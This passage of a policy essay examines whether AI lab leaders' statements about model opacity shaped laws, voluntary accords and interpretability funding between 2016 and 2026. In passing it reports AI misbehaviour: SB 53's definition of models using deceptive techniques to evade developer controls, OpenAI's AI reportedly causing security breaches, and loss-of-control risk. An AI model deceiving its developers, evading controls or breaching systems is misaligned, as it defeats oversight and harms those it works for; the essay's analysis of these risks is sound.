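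Amodei's essay on the urgency of interpretability had come out three months earlier, so he is the obvious candidate for having influenced the plan. He easily meets the second test. On the third, the passage does resemble his essay, where he had also written that developers can't say why a model makes a particular choice. But interpretability researchers had been describing the problem in those terms for years, and the passage doesn't mention him or his essay. It also leaves out the most distinctive parts of his argument, including the comparison with a medical scan, the race against more capable models and the 2027 deadline. On interpretability, he mainly asked for a rule requiring companies to disclose how they use it, whereas the plan offers research and doesn't require disclosure.

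Dean Ball, then a White House adviser on AI, was the plan's primary staff drafter, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*. Ball followed these debates closely and could have read about the problem in many places. Amodei may have helped put the subject on the agenda, but attributing the passage to him would require more evidence, such as an early draft or Ball's correspondence.

The passage is also the best evidence that the 2023 claim had no lasting effect in Washington. Andreessen Horowitz had called the problem resolved, and Sriram Krishnan, one of the administration's senior advisers on AI, had been a partner there until shortly before he joined the White House. Even so, the administration said the problem was still open.

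### California's SB 53

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025. It requires the largest frontier developers to write, follow and conspicuously publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. These include a model using "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

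That definition covers the danger Amodei fears most, but the duty to report deception only helps if the company notices it. The law does not require developers to use any particular method, such as interpretability, to look for deception.

The case for Anthropic's influence is stronger here than anywhere else before 2026. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that the company had helped pass SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. Anthropic endorsed the California bill before the final vote, and the law requires the kind of disclosure he had recommended in spring 2025. The published frameworks also resemble a policy that Anthropic first adopted in 2023 and other labs then imitated. However, an expert group appointed by Newsom had recommended more transparency in June 2025, and state senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, had been trying to regulate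 frontier models since early 2024.

Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, is a clearer example of influence. Anthropic wrote to him in July 2024 asking for specific changes, and the next month he publicly named the company and said he had accepted several of them. The changes limited when the state could penalise a company before any harm occurred. But the letter mostly concerned liability and enforcement, and Newsom vetoed the bill.

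### Whether any law requires understanding

If lawmakers thought the main danger was that companies don't understand their models, one would expect them to require companies to understand a model before releasing it. The table shows whether a lab could comply with each text using a model whose workings nobody can trace.

| Text | What it calls for | Could a model nobody understands comply? |
|---|---|---|
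| EU data protection regulation, 2016 | Meaningful information about automated decisions on people | Doubtful for a large neural network |
| House of Lords, 2018 (a recommendation) | A full explanation before use in important decisions | No |
| EU AI Act, 2024, high-risk uses | Outputs that deployers can interpret, and an account of the AI's role | Probably |
| EU AI Act and code, powerful general models | Evaluations, adversarial testing and incident reports | Yes |
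| White House plan, 2025 | Government research on interpretability | Yes, since it asks nothing of the lab here |
| SB 53, 2025 | A published safety framework and incident reports | Yes |

Laws about frontier models have required tests and disclosure. Rules that require explanations mostly cover decisions about individuals, such as whether to grant someone a loan, and most of them began before lab leaders had said much about understanding their models. An explanation gives a loan applicant a reason she can dispute, but people can't usefully demand a personal explanation for the harms that frontier-model laws try to prevent, such as future cyberattacks.

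This pattern fits Altman's view best. He told Congress in 2023 about tests, gradual releases and monitoring, and governments have since tried to check these. The pattern also fits Hinton's 2018 advice that regulators should judge AI on its performance. But Amodei himself opposed a law requiring companies to scan their models, because the method wasn't ready, and asked for disclosure instead, so the pattern doesn't show that lawmakers chose Altman's view over his.

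Lawmakers can't sensibly require a method that doesn't exist, so the lack of a requirement to look inside models doesn't show that they consider testing sufficient. If looking inside a model became a standard part of good evaluation, the European code's requirement for "state-of-the-art" evaluations would arguably cover it without any new law.

### Altman's changing requests

Altman's requests to Congress changed more than his remarks about understanding. In May 2023, he recommended a licensing agency, safety standards that included tests for dangerous abilities, and audits by independent experts. In May 2025, according to Cristiano Lima-Strong's introduction to Tech Policy Press's transcript of the hearing, he told senators that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous". When senators asked whether a federal standards institute should set standards for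 AI, he replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." Later in the hearing, he said he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

Politics explains the change better than progress in research does. A new president had promised to remove barriers to AI. Interpretability was still unsolved, and the models had become more powerful.

In 2026 Altman took another new position. He proposed an American-led international forum, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies and use access to advanced models as leverage.

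### The convergence of July 2026

By July, Altman of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic and Hassabis of Google DeepMind had each published a plan that called for outsiders to test frontier models before public release, Axios reported. They disagreed about who should have final authority. Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with the power to block releases from the start. Hassabis preferred a standards body that the industry would fund and the government would oversee, starting with voluntary reviews that could later become compulsory.

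In his June essay, Amodei wrote that transparency had been the right thing to ask for in 2023 and 2024, because nobody knew what form the dangers would take and a detailed law would probably have missed them. His position changed when the company's Claude Mythos Preview showed that a model could threaten computer security on a national scale. He now wanted compulsory testing by qualified outsiders for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. His proposals for regulating frontier models don't include interpretability.

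His comparison with aircraft is a little surprising, since he had called the labs' ignorance almost unprecedented. An aircraft maker can explain to the FAA why a wing should hold as well as demonstrate that it does, while an AI lab can offer mostly test results. His comparison with drugs fits better, because some drugs are also trusted on their results alone.

Axios attributed officials' alarm that summer to the models' power. The Trump administration publicly favoured deregulation, but fears about cyberattacks had led it to restrict or delay access to frontier models twice, first with Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The leaders' essays may have helped officials decide what to do next, but those fears were a more immediate reason to act.

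### Anthropic's draft bill

The framework that accompanied the essay, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, builds on what California and New York already require. It would require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months and would add independent evaluators, with a rating and assignment system to stop developers from shopping for the most lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Under the framework, Congress should override state laws only if the federal rules are at least as strict.

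In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The labs could pay their own evaluators, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

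The word "imminent" is hard to reconcile with Amodei's argument about opacity. He had written in 2025 that the danger from a deceptive model is difficult to prove because nobody can see inside it. A regulator who must prove an imminent catastrophe before acting would face the same difficulty, and would find it hardest to stop the models that people understood least.

Safety advocates were furious about Anthropic's draft bill. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress, and said it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it already was. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft translated the June framework into legal language and didn't contain everything the company wanted. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why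 Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argued that this answer was inadequate because a company that circulates a bill is showing lawmakers what it would accept. Anthropic soon said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Amodei's November proposal

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei went further and set out five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026) describes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models. Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company. The other two principles would limit the speed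 of AI development. One would prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement, perhaps by making companies wait before using a much stronger model to build the next. The other would moderate progress across the whole industry.

The government could block the internal training or commercial release of a model that presented "an unacceptable risk to the public". That standard gives regulators far more discretion than the October draft, which required that a catastrophe be imminent. The backlash may have pushed Amodei towards the broader wording, although he had also written of "unacceptable risks" in his June essay.

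None of the principles requires anyone to examine a model's internal workings. Even the lab leader most worried about how poorly models are understood has not asked Congress to require labs to understand a model before releasing it.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's ideas met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any law they passed.

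### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture". The phrase means that an industry has come to control the rules meant to restrain it. Large labs already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated certification process, while a start-up might have neither.

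Sacks sees the risk of regulatory capture as a reason to avoid regulation. People on the left share his suspicion but want regulation written by someone other than the AI companies. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thought Trump was foolish to say that no regulation was needed, but didn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Karpf similarly asked whether the industry should police itself.

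The October draft gives some support to the charge of regulatory capture, because it would have overridden some state laws, made it very hard to block a model and let labs pay their examiners. The November plan supports the charge less. It would let the government halt Anthropic's own training runs, which a company trying to capture its regulator would be unlikely to propose. A leading lab could still benefit from a limit on the pace of development that also slowed its rivals. Lawmakers can reduce the risk of capture by applying the rules only to the few companies training the most powerful models, as SB 53 does with its heaviest duties, and by taking technical advice from people the labs don't pay.

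### Trump's statements and the September accord

President Trump's position on AI changed several times in autumn 2026. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (September 2026). On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Pichai, Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Huang and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026).

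From late September on, Trump consistently preferred promises by companies to laws, so these remarks are less contradictory than they sound. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control: companies monitor their models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks whether the controls work, and a board committee oversees everyone. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

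Amodei suggests that the accord recommended steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had called for earlier that month. The timing fits, and he signed the accord. But the accord's outside auditors, who check a company's controls, are much less intrusive than evaluators with an employee's access, and banks have long used the same combination of internal controls, internal checks and outside audits. The accord's most specific clause requires companies to ensure that their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all recently disclosed incidents of roughly that kind, and these incidents explain the clause better than anything a leader had written.

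A company could meet the accord's terms without understanding its models. Brockman, who called the black box a myth in 2019, and Amodei, who thinks the labs' ignorance about their models is dangerous, could therefore both sign the accord despite disagreeing.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Outsiders have come closest to examining models as the labs do through voluntary arrangements. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six members of METR's staff access similar to an employee's, and compared their role to that of the government examiners who work inside large banks. The company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently, but *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November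 2026) says OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

Amodei's influence is easy to establish here because he proposed embedded evaluators in September and his own company brought them in a month later. He now wants a law that would give them "roughly employee-like access" at every frontier company. Such access matters more when nobody fully understands the models, since an outsider who sees only finished test results can't tell which worrying results the company investigated and which it explained away.

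OpenAI's chosen evaluators include Transluce and Goodfire, which are best known for research on what happens inside neural networks. Interpretability may therefore become part of the oversight of frontier models through these agreements before it appears in any law. However, each group works within a scope agreed with OpenAI, and none has the power of a bank examiner, who works for a regulator that can order the bank to stop.

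## Effects on money for interpretability research

Goodfire, which sells tools for looking inside neural networks, was one of the groups that OpenAI brought in as evaluators in November 2026. The same month, The Information reported in *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* that OpenAI had explored buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire had raised its first $7 million two years earlier.

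Lab leaders' admissions that nobody understands AI may have brought in some of this money. The evidence that they influenced a particular grant or investment is stronger if the funder cited a lab leader who had spoken before the funding decision. It is weaker if the leader's own company paid, because that doesn't necessarily show that the leader persuaded anyone else to value the research.

### DARPA's explainable AI programme

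The labs had no part in creating the first large funding programme. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, asked for proposals in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, dated 10 August 2016. OpenAI was then eight months old, and Brockman didn't testify to the Senate until November.

DARPA wanted AI to explain itself because it believed soldiers and analysts wouldn't make full use of AI until they trusted it. Nextgov's *DARPA Wants Artificial Intelligence To Explain Itself* (2016) quotes the agency's example of an intelligence analyst who gets a computer's advice about what to investigate and "needs to understand why the algorithm has recommended certain activity".

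DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification*, from February 2018, lists $11.1 million for the programme in the 2017 fiscal year, $18.4 million for 2018 and a request for $22 million for 2019, a total of $51.5 million. The programme ran until 2021, so its final cost was probably higher. One contractor, Charles River Analytics, valued its four-year contract at close to $8 million.

Most of this money went to explainability. DARPA wanted models that people could interpret and software that turned those models into explanations for their users. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* adds a third aim, learning what makes an explanation work psychologically. One planned prototype would build an explainable model of an existing black box, the kind of after-the-fact explanation that Rudin distrusts. But some of the money helped pay for research on individual neurons, including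 David Bau's work, as a doctoral student at MIT, on what single units in image networks detect.

DARPA also funded Assured Autonomy, a programme that grew out of its explainable AI programme and aimed to guarantee that learning systems would behave safely, using mathematical verification and simulated tests. DARPA budgeted $14.7 million for it in 2018 and requested $18 million for 2019, not much less than for explainable AI. The agency was therefore funding both understanding and testing several years before Altman and Amodei disagreed about which mattered more.

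### OpenAI's Superalignment pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team led by Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, Leike said the goal was to solve the problem within four years, by mid-2027. Interpretability was one part of the plan, and the team hoped to automate the search for signs of trouble inside a model.

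In the announcement, OpenAI wrote, "We don't have a solution for steering and controlling a potentially superintelligent AI," as quoted by Fortune (2024). The company promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over four years. That share would shrink as OpenAI added computing power, falling to 2% of the total if capacity grew tenfold, for example.

In December 2023 OpenAI added $10 million in grants for outside researchers, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Interpretability was again one of several subjects eligible for funding.

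Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that OpenAI never gave it the promised computing power. They spoke anonymously, and some may have had grievances, but Leike wrote publicly when he resigned in May 2024 that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team that month, less than a year after announcing it.

This is the clearest case of a lab leader's warning being followed by a promise of money from his own company. Sutskever publicly committed OpenAI to the plan, but the company apparently didn't keep the promise, and he evidently couldn't make sure that his team got the chips. The team did get some resources, since it produced the GPT-4 autoencoder that OpenAI published in June 2024.

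### Public and charitable grants

University researchers had a more basic problem because they couldn't see inside the largest models at all. In May 2024 the US National Science Foundation announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern University for the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared system that lets researchers study large models' internal computations. NSF called this "a capability currently unavailable in academia". Bau, by then a professor at Northeastern, led the project and called the strength of large neural networks "one of the greatest mysteries in science today" in Northeastern's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI*.

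The admissions by Sutskever and Pichai came before the grant and could have influenced it. But NSF's stated reason was about access to models, and the project's future leader had been studying neurons since DARPA funded his earlier work. His research explains the grant at least as well as anything a chief executive said. NSF also committed the $9 million in stages. HigherGov's record of the award, *National Deep Inference Fabric for Large AI Systems*, shows an initial commitment of $1.6 million, later raised to $6.2 million.

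Charities offered larger sums, though for a wider range of work. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz, invited proposals for technical research on AI safety and expected to spend about $40 million. The request covered 21 topics, including several kinds of interpretability. It can't have been prompted by Amodei's essay calling for more interpretability work, which he published in April. However, Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, the lab that talked most about interpretability.

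In 2026, Schmidt Sciences, a foundation set up by Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, issued a call for proposals specifically on interpretability, seeking ways to detect and reduce deceptive behaviour in language models. Amodei had stressed this danger a year earlier and may have influenced the call. But many safety researchers shared his concern, and Schmidt had been funding work on controlling advanced AI since at least 2023.

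In Britain, AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI under control, including interpretability. It argued that existing methods probably wouldn't be good enough for more capable systems. Anthropic was among the first contributors. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including about £5.6 million from OpenAI. Because both governments and labs were paying into the fund, it is hard to treat the money as independent evidence that the labs had persuaded the government.

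### Goodfire and its investors

Goodfire's investors gave commercial reasons from the start. When the company raised $7 million in 2024, Nnamdi Iregbulem of Lightspeed Venture Partners expected AI developers to buy its tools. Goodfire quoted him as saying the tools would let developers "interact with models in entirely new ways".

Goodfire raised $50 million in its next round, in April 2025. Menlo Ventures led the round, and Anthropic took part. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, said in Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* that Anthropic had invested because it considered mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable.

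In *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think*, Menlo Ventures said it invested because AI would soon be everywhere and people would "not be comfortable with letting black boxes govern our lives". Amodei's essay came out about a week after the announcement, so it can't have persuaded the investors, though he had been making similar arguments for years. Menlo was a major investor in Anthropic and ran a start-up fund with it, so it would have known his views already.

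PYMNTS's *Anthropic-Backed Goodfire Raises $50 Million to Access AI’s ‘Internal Thoughts’* repeats a report that this was Anthropic's first investment in another start-up. The size of the stake is less certain. AIM Research's *If AI Writes All the Code Then Why Did Anthropic Invest* says, without giving a source, that Anthropic invested $1 million through the fund it runs with Menlo. Menlo, which was in a better position to know, called it a direct investment. If the $1 million figure is right, Anthropic supplied 2% of the $50 million round. Anthropic's name and Amodei's endorsement may have been worth more to Goodfire than the cash.

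In February 2026 Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. B Capital led the round, and the investors included Eric Schmidt. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* doesn't name Anthropic among them, though its list ends with "and others". The company wrote that people had never deployed "such a transformative technology so quickly with such limited understanding". This resembles Amodei's claim that the lack of understanding was unprecedented, but Goodfire had been saying since at least its previous funding round that nobody understood how models fail.

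By then it also had results to show investors. It said it had halved a language model's hallucinations (invented facts) by using interpretability in training. It had also found a new class of biological markers for Alzheimer's disease by examining a model trained on medical data. An investor could find these results attractive without believing that AI might escape human control.

OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire seems to have come from a security failure. According to The Information, Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times that summer, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside OpenAI. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. He was considering a very expensive purchase, although he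 had said in his Geneva interview two years earlier that OpenAI could do without this kind of understanding.

The talks also complicate Goodfire's role as an outside evaluator. A company that hopes to sell itself to OpenAI has a reason to avoid embarrassing OpenAI, and OpenAI's main rival already owns part of Goodfire.

### Who paid, and what they said

| Date and funder | Amount | Source of the figure | Stated reason | Lab leader's part |
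|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016, DARPA | $51.5 million for 2017–2019, including a $22 million request | DARPA | Military users need to understand and trust AI | None; the decision came first |
| July 2023, OpenAI | 20% of the computing power it then had, over four years | AXRP and Fortune | Nobody knew how to control superintelligent AI | Sutskever co-led the team, and his company was to pay |
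| December 2023, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt | $10 million, several subjects | OpenAI's announcement | Superhuman AI needs new safety research | The leaders' company was a funder |
| May 2024, NSF | $9 million announced, $6.2 million committed so far | NSF and HigherGov | Academics couldn't see inside large models | No clear part |
| 2024, Goodfire's first investors | $7 million | Goodfire | Developers will want the tools | No clear part |
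| February 2025, Open Philanthropy | About $40 million, 21 topics | The foundation's call | AI safety needs more technical research | Came before Amodei's essay |
| April 2025, Goodfire's second round | $50 million | Goodfire | People won't accept black boxes everywhere | Amodei endorsed it, and Anthropic invested |
| July 2025, AISI and partners | £15 million, later £27 million, many topics | British government announcements | Current methods of control may not be enough | Anthropic contributed, and OpenAI joined later |
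| February 2026, Goodfire's third round | $150 million | Goodfire | Models are powerful but poorly understood | Wording resembles Amodei's |

Lab leaders' influence on interpretability funding is easiest to see where their own companies paid for the research. Most funding decisions by outsiders have other good explanations or were made before the statement most likely to have influenced them.

### Spending inside the labs

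The labs' own teams have probably received more money than most of these grants provided, but the labs don't publish interpretability budgets. Axios reported that by September 2026 every frontier lab had a team trying to work out what its AI was doing. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on testing its alignment methods, wrote that month that auditing models was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability.

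Lab leaders have announced goals for interpretability research more readily than the resources committed to it. Amodei gave Anthropic's interpretability researchers a 2027 deadline but didn't say how many people or chips they would have. Eight people signed Google DeepMind's December 2025 announcement of its interpretability team's new direction, which shows that the team had at least eight members but not how many it had in total.

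Some interpretability research uses a lot of hardware. Google DeepMind said that making Gemma Scope 2, its free set of interpretability tools, required storing about 110 petabytes of data, enough to fill more than 100,000 one-terabyte laptops.

Even a published budget would be hard to interpret, because the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved away from trying to understand whole models. A lab could double its interpretability budget while spending less on pursuing the complete understanding its chief executive talks about. That would be a retreat only if complete understanding had been achievable.

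### One year's funding and one lab's computing bill

The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024. The identifiable funding for interpretability research outside the labs that year came from the National Science Foundation, Goodfire's first investors and some of OpenAI's $10 million in grants.

A low estimate counts only NSF's first commitment and Goodfire's $7 million:

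$1.6 million + $7 million = $8.6 million, or about 0.12% of $7 billion

A high estimate counts NSF's full grant and treats all of OpenAI's grants as interpretability funding:

$9 million + $7 million + $10 million = $26 million, or about 0.37% of $7 billion

For every $1,000 that OpenAI spent on computing, these funders provided about $1 to $4 for interpretability. The high estimate overstates their funding because the NSF grant covers several years and OpenAI's grants also paid for other safety research. But both estimates leave out small donations and university salaries.

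The biggest omission is the labs' own teams. If the labs together employed 100 people on interpretability in 2024, at $1 million each including computing, the high total would rise to $126 million, or 1.8% of OpenAI's computing bill. The real figure could be several times higher or lower. Comparing the whole field's funding with one lab's bill also makes interpretability look better funded than it was, because OpenAI was only one of several companies spending billions.

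Funding grew quickly the next year. Goodfire's second round, Open Philanthropy's call and the Alignment Project's first £15 million (about $20 million) totaled about $110 million. Even if all of that had gone to interpretability, it would have been 1.6% of OpenAI's 2024 computing bill, and the company spent more in 2025. The 0.01% estimate from *If Anyone Builds It* is much lower partly because it compares interpretability with spending across the whole industry.

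### A field with its own investors

On a hopeful reading, lab leaders helped create a field that can now raise money without them. Goodfire raised $207 million in its first three rounds, about four times what DARPA budgeted for explainable AI over three years. Its investors expect customers to pay to understand their models, so the investors have a reason to keep funding the work even if the charities lose interest.

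But the leaders probably helped the field more by hiring researchers than by giving public warnings. Many of Goodfire's researchers learned to do this work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Olah's team at Anthropic developed several of the methods that other groups now use. The labs paid these researchers for years before any venture capitalist was interested. Amodei deserves some credit, since his company supported a large interpretability team when the work had few obvious commercial uses.

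A less flattering reading is that spending has stayed small compared with the urgency the leaders profess. Amodei considers it close to unacceptable to be totally ignorant of how very powerful AI works, yet if the reported figure is right, his company put $1 million into the best-known start-up working on the problem. OpenAI said it didn't know how to control superintelligent AI, promised a fifth of its computing power to find out, and apparently never delivered it. Buying Goodfire would cost OpenAI more than ten times the total of all the priced items in the table, but that money would go to Goodfire's shareholders and wouldn't by itself pay for any research.

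Low spending doesn't prove that the leaders were insincere. A young field may not have enough trained people to use much more money well, and Google DeepMind's disappointing results with autoencoders suggest that a bigger budget in 2023 might have paid for a lot of work on the wrong method. Anthropic's $1 million is probably also a small part of its interpretability spending, since it has a large team of its own.

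This defence is weaker for computing power. Anthropic's researchers could easily have used more of it in their 2024 search for Claude 3 Sonnet's features. Leike's team already had researchers in place and experiments planned, and he said it was short of chips while OpenAI was buying billions of dollars' worth of them.
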